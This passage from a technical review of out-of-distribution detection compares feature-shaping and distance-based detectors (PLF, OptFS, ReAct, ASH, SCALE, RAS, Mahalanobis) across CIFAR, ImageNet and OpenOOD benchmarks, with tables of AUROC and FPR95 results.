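| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 70.2 | 52.9 | 46.3 | 46.0 |
| ImageNet-1K, ResNet-50 | 57.5 | 28.4 | 29.8 | 29.9 |
| ImageNet-1K, MobileNet-V2 | 58.9 | 36.7 | 33.6 | 33.2 |

On the CIFAR datasets, the discarded statistics clearly help. On ImageNet with ResNet-50, the mean does slightly better than either of them, so the pooled feature alone can provide the whole gain. Hassan and colleagues found the same pattern when they combined Catalyst with a nearest-neighbour detector, with the maximum working best on CIFAR and the mean on ImageNet.

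Of the other statistics, the median made detection worse, and entropy helped only on some networks. Catalyst improved only slightly on SCALE at telling CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100. Hassan and colleagues tested it only on convolutional networks and expect that extending it to transformers will take substantial further work.

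## How derived features compare on benchmarks

The widest comparison that includes all three derived shaping functions, VRA-P, OptFS and PLF, uses ImageNet-1K and the eight OOD datasets from the OptFS experiments. Zhao and colleagues ran those experiments on eight networks: two convolutional networks, four transformers and two MLP-Mixers. Mondal and colleagues later added results for PLF on four of these networks.

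### ImageNet with eight OOD datasets

The table shows averages over the eight OOD datasets, in percent. Except for the maximum softmax probability, every method computes the energy score.

| Method | ResNet-50: FPR95 | ResNet-50: AUROC | ViT-B/16: FPR95 | ViT-B/16: AUROC | Eight networks: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 69.30 | 76.26 | 69.84 | 77.40 | 78.48 |
| Energy score | 60.97 | 81.01 | 73.96 | 67.65 | 74.39 |
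| ReAct | 42.29 | 86.54 | 73.82 | 76.86 | 81.32 |
| VRA-P | 37.97 | 88.58 | 98.39 | 35.66 | 38.21 |
| OptFS | 39.75 | 88.56 | 69.52 | 82.66 | 83.00 |
| PLF | 35.82 | 89.36 | 67.73 | 81.06 | – |
| ASH-S | 34.70 | 90.25 | 99.48 | 18.52 | 38.29 |

On ResNet-50, all three derived functions do much better than the energy score and beat ReAct. PLF has the lowest FPR95 of the element-wise methods, but ASH-S, which uses the whole feature, does slightly better.

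OptFS has the highest mean AUROC over all eight networks, at 83.00% with the energy score and 83.23% with the largest logit, the score its derivation assumes. ReAct, which uses a single threshold, is less than two points behind. VRA-P and ASH-S fail on all the transformers and MLP-Mixers, probably because they discard negative activations, so they average only 38%. VRA-P and OptFS are both derived by maximising a gap between means, so deriving a rule from an objective does not by itself make it robust.

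With the largest logit as the score, OptFS raises mean AUROC from 77.82% to 83.23% but lowers mean FPR95 only from 66.28% to 65.53%. On the two MLP-Mixers, it lowers AUROC, from 82.99% to 78.46% on one and from 81.86% to 78.85% on the other. Hand-made rules can vary far more between these two networks. ASH-B, for example, has an AUROC of 83% on the larger MLP-Mixer and 22% on the smaller one.

On the four networks tested with both PLF and OptFS, the mean AUROCs are almost equal, at 85.5% for PLF and 85.2% for OptFS with the energy score. PLF's mean FPR95 is clearly better, at 54.3% against 59.9%. This may be because Mondal and colleagues chose PLF's parameters for this benchmark by minimising FPR95 on the tuning images. OptFS used only ID data. PLF has no results on the other four networks, which include both MLP-Mixers.

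Much of PLF's benefit on ViT-B/16 comes from correcting the energy score, which performs worse there than the maximum softmax probability. PLF lowers FPR95 by only two points relative to the maximum softmax probability.

### Mixed results on CIFAR

Zhao and colleagues also tested three networks on each of the CIFAR datasets and concluded that feature shaping seems ineffective on small datasets. On CIFAR-10, the energy score without shaping had a mean AUROC of 91.2%, compared with 87.7% for OptFS and 85.2% for ReAct. On CIFAR-100, the differences were small: 81.5% for the energy score, 82.0% for OptFS and 81.0% for ReAct.

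These averages hide a large difference between networks. The table gives AUROC in percent for the two networks on which PLF also has results:

| ID dataset and network | Energy score | ReAct | OptFS | PLF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet | 93.5 | 76.5 | 94.1 | 95.3 |
| CIFAR-10, MLP-Mixer | 82.8 | 81.9 | 71.8 | 81.7 |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet | 80.2 | 78.3 | 82.4 | 82.0 |
| CIFAR-100, MLP-Mixer | 75.3 | 75.9 | 74.7 | 73.5 |

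The two derived functions improve detection on the DenseNet and harm it on the MLP-Mixer. On the third network, a fine-tuned ViT-B/16, the energy score, ReAct and OptFS are within 0.3 points of one another on both datasets. Dataset size therefore seems to matter less than the network. PLF has a lower FPR95 than the energy score in all four rows, which is again consistent with the quantity it was meant to minimise.

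### The combined OpenOOD results

Mondal et al. and Guglielmo and Masana both used OpenOOD and its standard trained networks. Their averages agree closely for the methods they both tested, so it is reasonable to combine them.

Mondal and colleagues miscalculated the ImageNet-200 averages for most of the baselines. They gave the far-OOD result twice the weight of the near-OOD result, which is right only for the CIFAR benchmarks. ImageNet-200 has two near-OOD and three far-OOD datasets. The correct average is 87.52% rather than 88.07% for the energy score, and 89.29% rather than 90.06% for ASH. PLF's own average of 89.60% is correct, so PLF moves from second to first place in their ImageNet-200 comparison.

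The combined table gives AUROC in percent, averaged over all OOD datasets in each benchmark:

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 | ImageNet-1K | Mean of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 89.83 | 78.60 | 87.41 | 81.55 | 84.3 |
| Energy score | 90.00 | 80.15 | 87.51 | 84.03 | 85.4 |
| ReAct | 89.31 | 80.52 | 88.13 | 87.15 | 86.3 |
| VRA-P | 89.31 | 80.53 | 88.26 | 87.77 | 86.5 |
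| PLF | 91.40 | 80.60 | 89.60 | 89.00 | 87.7 |
| RAS | 90.24 | 82.09 | 89.51 | 86.55 | 87.1 |
| ASH-S | 82.90 | 81.52 | 90.51 | 89.68 | 86.2 |
| SCALE | 85.18 | 81.29 | 90.29 | 90.42 | 86.8 |
| AdaSCALE-A | 86.70 | 81.58 | 90.82 | 91.62 | 87.7 |
| Nearest neighbours | 92.19 | 81.66 | 88.52 | 82.55 | 86.2 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 91.40 | 82.00 | 85.86 | 82.63 | 85.5 |
| ViM | 91.88 | 79.46 | 86.23 | 84.44 | 85.5 |
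| GradNorm | 56.67 | 69.47 | 79.66 | 83.34 | 72.3 |

The nearest-neighbour detector scores a picture by its distance to the k-th closest ID feature. AdaSCALE is a version of SCALE that slightly perturbs each picture, measures how far the activations shift, and uses that shift to adjust the amount of scaling. This requires an extra backward pass. Guglielmo and Masana found that ODIN, which also needs a backward pass, took almost five times as long as the energy score on a ResNet-18, while RAS added only 6%.

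Mondal and colleagues report that PLF came first on ImageNet-1K and was the only one of 21 methods to finish in the top three on every dataset. But their comparison left out SCALE, and its ASH results match those of ASH-B, not the stronger ASH-S. SCALE and ASH-S both beat PLF on ImageNet-1K and ImageNet-200. On CIFAR-100, PLF drops out of the top three because RAS, ASH-S, SCALE, the nearest-neighbour detector and the relative Mahalanobis distance all score higher.

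Unlike SCALE, PLF improves on the energy score on all four datasets. It also ties for the highest mean in the table. This makes it a reasonable choice among these methods for an unfamiliar convolutional network.

RAS is a strong alternative, though, because its mean is only about half a point lower and it needs no OOD images for tuning. On ImageNet-200 the two differ by 0.09 points, much less than the standard deviation of PLF's AUROC across training runs, which is about one point.

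Mondal and colleagues designed PLF and also produced all of its scores in these comparisons. They published their OpenOOD code, so others can check the results. Guglielmo and Masana tested neither PLF nor OptFS. Outside image classification, PLF had mixed results in the radio-transmitter tests described earlier.

### Near-OOD and far-OOD gains

PLF's tuning images came from a near-OOD dataset on CIFAR and from a far-OOD dataset on ImageNet. If PLF had mainly learned to recognise its tuning data, one would expect it to improve most on the corresponding group. The table shows the change in AUROC relative to the energy score, in percentage points, with RAS for comparison:

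| ID dataset | PLF's tuning images | PLF: near | PLF: far | RAS: near | RAS: far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Near-OOD | +1.9 | +1.2 | +0.8 | 0.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | Near-OOD | −0.2 | +0.8 | 0.0 | +2.9 |
| ImageNet-200 | Far-OOD | +0.8 | +3.0 | +0.8 | +2.8 |
| ImageNet-1K | Far-OOD | +2.3 | +6.8 | +0.9 | +3.6 |

On three of the four datasets, PLF improved more on the group that supplied its tuning images. RAS shows the same pattern on all three without using any OOD images, and its gains on ImageNet-200 are almost identical to PLF's. The tuning images are therefore probably not the main reason for the pattern, although they may have added to PLF's large far-OOD gain on ImageNet-1K.

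On ImageNet-1K, PLF falls behind SCALE mainly on near-OOD data, where it reaches 78.2% and SCALE reaches 81.3%. On far-OOD data they are almost equal, at 96.2% and 96.5%.

### Covariate shift

Mondal and colleagues also tested whether detectors flag covariate shift, keeping the settings they had tuned for semantic shift. They used the ImageNet-1K ResNet-50 and eight datasets. The table gives AUROC in percent:

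| Shifted data | Energy score | PLF | Temperature scaling | GradNorm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted pictures (ImageNet-C) | 82.54 | 84.70 | 86.29 | 80.11 |
| Newly collected photographs (ImageNet-V2) | 58.63 | 58.09 | 58.36 | 54.38 |
| Other styles (ImageNet-R) | 87.03 | 86.27 | 83.81 | 69.66 |
| Adversarial pictures (AutoAttack) | 84.95 | 86.70 | 87.94 | 81.16 |
| Adversarial pictures (PGD) | 57.45 | 62.09 | 63.41 | 53.92 |
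| Generated pictures (Stable Diffusion) | 73.10 | 72.03 | 70.60 | 55.42 |
| Generated pictures (BigGAN) | 42.39 | 53.97 | 61.56 | 75.60 |
| Pictures with several labels | 66.20 | 65.99 | 61.89 | 51.12 |
| Average | 69.04 | 71.23 | 71.73 | 65.17 |

PLF has the second-highest average of the 21 methods. It leads the energy score by 2.2 points, but by only 0.9 without the BigGAN pictures, where it raises AUROC from worse than guessing to slightly better than guessing. On four of the eight datasets, PLF does slightly worse than the energy score.

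It is hard to explain why temperature scaling ranks first. The method divides all logits by a constant, the temperature, before computing the maximum softmax probability. At a temperature near 1, it is almost the same as the ordinary maximum softmax probability, and at a very high temperature it ranks pictures by how far the largest logit exceeds the average logit. On the BigGAN pictures, the ordinary maximum softmax probability has an AUROC of 41% and the largest logit 42%, so 62% for temperature scaling is surprising. If the temperature scaling row contains an error, PLF may be the best of the methods tested.

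Guglielmo and Masana ran the opposite test on ImageNet-1K, in which pictures with covariate shift count as ID and the detector should flag only unfamiliar classes. The energy score's AUROC falls from 84.0% to 66.7%. GradNorm, one of the weakest methods at flagging covariate shift, drops only from 83.3% to 75.2% and comes second to ASH, which scores 76.3%. RAS reaches 70.3%. PLF has no result on this test, where its success at flagging covariate shift could well be a disadvantage.

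### The same score on two networks

The distance-based methods do best on the CIFAR datasets. The nearest-neighbour detector leads the combined table on CIFAR-10, and the relative Mahalanobis distance comes within 0.1 points of the lead on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet-1K with ResNet-50, both do worse than the energy score. The nearest-neighbour detector's AUROC there is 97% on textures but only 63% on SSB-hard, compared with 72% for the maximum softmax probability.

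This does not mean that distances fail on ImageNet in general. Guglielmo and Masana tested a ViT-B/16 on the same OOD datasets, with very different results (AUROC in percent):

| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| SCALE | 90.42 | 68.64 |
| ReAct | 87.15 | 79.12 |
| RAS | 86.55 | 81.48 |
| Energy score | 84.03 | 72.35 |
| GradNorm | 83.34 | 40.76 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 82.63 | 87.60 |
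| Nearest neighbours | 82.55 | 84.13 |
| Maximum softmax probability | 81.55 | 81.03 |
| Mahalanobis | 66.72 | 87.18 |

The Mahalanobis distance is the worst of these methods on ResNet-50 but the second best on ViT-B/16, while SCALE drops from first on ResNet-50 to second-last on ViT-B/16. On the transformer, RAS gains nine points over the energy score but only matches the maximum softmax probability. The best shaping method tested on this network, AdaSCALE, reached 82.4%, about five points below the relative Mahalanobis distance. For a transformer, changing the score may help more than shaping the feature for the energy score.

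Shaping can also improve a distance-based score. Guglielmo and Masana applied RAS before computing the Mahalanobis distance. On a CIFAR-100 ResNet-18, this reduced average FPR95 from 79.5% to 50.0%, while scaling all features to equal length reduced it only to 72.9%. On a Swin transformer, RAS reduced it from 52.4% to 37.6%, slightly better than the 38.9% from equal-length scaling. RAS lowered ViM's AUROC on ImageNet-1K from 84.3% to 82.5%, although they describe it as helping whichever score follows it.

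Neither team tested the feature norm alone. The closest substitute is GradNorm, which ranks confident predictions almost entirely by the norm. Its AUROC is 83% on the ImageNet-1K ResNet-50, but only 57% on CIFAR-10 and 41% on ViT-B/16. Park and colleagues reported 92% for the plain norm on CIFAR-10, using other trained networks and a different mix of OOD data, so small changes in the setup may greatly affect the results. RAS, which removes all differences in the norm, does better than GradNorm on all five networks.

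### Training recipes and the geometry of features

Rankings can also change between networks with the same architecture. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* summarises an experiment by Krumpl and colleagues, who ran 21 post-hoc detectors on 56 ResNet-50 networks, each trained on ImageNet with a different recipe. No detector was best for every recipe. Average AUROC rose with classification accuracy from adversarially trained networks up to the original recipe, then fell slightly for recipes that gain accuracy through strong regularisation, such as mixing pairs of training images.

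OpenOOD's ImageNet-1K results for ResNet-50 come from a single trained network, so the one- or two-point differences between PLF, ASH-S and SCALE might not hold for a ResNet-50 trained with a different recipe.

The *Systematic Analysis*, by Claudio Claros-Olivares and Austin Brockmeier, reports its own comparison of 22 scores, which did not include OptFS or PLF. It used four datasets of small images and grouped the OOD datasets into near, mid and far by their distance from the ID data in the feature space of CLIP, a separate image-and-text network. On VGG-13, a convolutional network, the energy score and the largest logit did best on near-OOD data. On more distant data, most of the best scores compare a feature with class averages or decision boundaries. On a fine-tuned vision transformer, most of the leading scores on mid-OOD and far-OOD data were based on residuals, as in ViM.

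Results differ again on medical images. According to the same paper, no score beat the maximum softmax probability across all sources of failure on one benchmark, while feature-based scores did best on another.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier then asked whether one can predict which scores will work best for a network without any OOD data. They summarised each network with eight measurements of neural collapse, such as how closely the head's weights align with the class means. Networks with similar measurements tended to have similar rankings of scores, with correlations between 0.37 and 0.70. The association partly remained after they controlled for classification performance.

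They trained a simple model on VGG-13 networks to turn the eight measurements into a shortlist of scores, and applied it to ResNet-18 networks. To evaluate a shortlist, they measured how far its best member fell short of the best of all 22 scores. The measure is AUGRC, which averages the risk of accepting a mistaken prediction over all thresholds. Lower values are better:

| Choice of scores | Near-OOD | Mid-OOD | Far-OOD |
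|---|---|---|---|
| Best single fixed score | 2.08 | 3.56 | 2.57 |
| Random shortlist of the same size | 1.46 | 1.38 | 1.43 |
| Predicted shortlist | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.50 |

The predicted shortlist cuts the shortfall by 55% to 80% compared with the best fixed score. But it contains about eight of the 22 scores, and the evaluation assumes that the user picks the best score on the shortlist. A random shortlist of the same size gives about half of the improvement on near-OOD and far-OOD data, and most of it on mid-OOD data.

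The predicted shortlists did no better than random ones on 47 ImageNet networks and on fine-tuned transformers. The measurements therefore help mainly between closely related convolutional networks. For other networks, a user still has to compare detectors on OOD data similar to what the system will receive in use.
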